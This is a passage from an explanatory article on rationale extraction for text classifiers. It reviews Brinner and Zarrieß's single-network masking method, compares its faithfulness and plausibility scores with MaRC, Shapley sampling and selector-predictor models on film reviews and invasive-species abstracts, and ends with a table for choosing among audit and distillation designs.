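2. The mask for the true class produces two altered texts, one that keeps the important words and one that keeps the rest. Words fade into padding, as in the researchers' earlier method, MaRC.
3. The same network classifies both altered texts. The mask improves if the kept words lead to the true class and the remaining words don't.

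Errors in the third step change only how the network produces masks, not how it classifies altered texts. This removes the usual incentive for a private code, because the classifier never learns to interpret the selector's choices. It also avoids interlocking, because the classifier learns from full texts however poor the early masks are.

Brinner and Zarrieß tested the network on film reviews and on INAS, a set of 954 abstracts about invasive species, labelled with the hypotheses they address. The table compares the network with two post-hoc methods applied to an ordinary classifier and with a selector-predictor model of the 2016 type. The last column measures overlap with human annotations.

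| Dataset | Method | F1 for class | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness | F1 for words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | MaRC | 0.965 | 0.036 | 0.478 | 0.404 |
| | Shapley sampling | 0.965 | −0.029 | 0.827 | 0.390 |
| | Selector and predictor | 0.930 | −0.024 | 0.210 | 0.449 |
| | Single network | 0.975 | −0.029 | 0.851 | 0.466 |
| INAS | MaRC | 0.776 | 0.040 | 0.459 | 0.336 |
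| | Shapley sampling | 0.776 | −0.012 | 0.587 | 0.301 |
| | Selector and predictor | 0.753 | −0.052 | 0.367 | 0.286 |
| | Single network | 0.777 | 0.088 | 0.697 | 0.362 |

The single network classified texts as well as the ordinary classifier did and had the best comprehensiveness on both datasets, but its sufficiency on INAS was worse than that of all three alternatives in the table. Brinner and Zarrieß suggest that a few strong words scattered through the text give the best sufficiency, whereas their masks tend to cover longer passages. The network takes longer to train, but it needs only one pass to explain a new text, while MaRC or Shapley sampling needs hundreds.

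It is less clear that the single network's explanations are more faithful than the post-hoc ones. The faithfulness scores for MaRC and Shapley sampling come from the ordinary classifier, but the single network's scores come from its own classifier. That classifier shares most of its parameters with the masks, so training the masks also changes the classifier, possibly in ways that make it easier to explain. Running Shapley sampling on the single network would show how much of the advantage comes from better word choices. The scores are also averages over nineteen rationale lengths, from 5% to 95% of the text, so they are weak evidence about short rationales.

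Two other details limit what the results show about errors and plausibility. Training rewards only the masks for true classes, so when the network misclassifies a text, the mask for the predicted class depends on what the network learned from other texts. The faithfulness scores don't test that mask because they use the probability of the true class. The researchers also chose which version of the network to keep partly by its overlap with human marks on validation texts. The good overlap therefore involved some human guidance, although the marks were never a training target.

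Brinner and Zarrieß make a strong case against using a separate teacher when building a new classifier. Their method doesn't help an auditor whose classifier is already in use, because it explains a newly trained network rather than the existing one. An auditor could adapt the method by freezing the existing classifier and training only an added layer to produce masks from its internal features. This would leave the original predictions unchanged, but the masks might be worse because the rest of the network could not adapt to producing them.

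### Choosing a design

The choice depends mainly on which model will make the decisions and whether it can change.

| Situation | Preferable design | Main thing to check |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier is in use and needs an audit | Frozen teacher, with its own predicted class as the target | Sufficiency and comprehensiveness on the teacher, including its errors |
| A small model will replace a trusted large one | Distillation of predictions together with explanations or selections, as in REKD | Accuracy, and agreement on data that separates cues which usually occur together |
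| A new classifier has to explain itself and may read the whole text | Single network | Faithfulness of the mask for the predicted class, including on errors |
| The final prediction must use only the visible words | Selector and predictor, with a frozen full-text classifier to help training | Accuracy from rationales, and a separate classifier to detect codes |
| A new classifier's explanations must resemble human ones | Joint training with human marks, as in UNIREX | Accuracy, faithfulness and plausibility, each reported separately |

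An organisation that wants to both audit a classifier and replace it should train two students, because mixing the two targets can hide the teacher's errors. The first student should be trained only on the teacher's outputs, and its rationales should include as many words as it needs to reproduce them. If those rationales reveal a shortcut such as "read more", the organisation can remove that phrase from the training data or correct the teacher before training the replacement.
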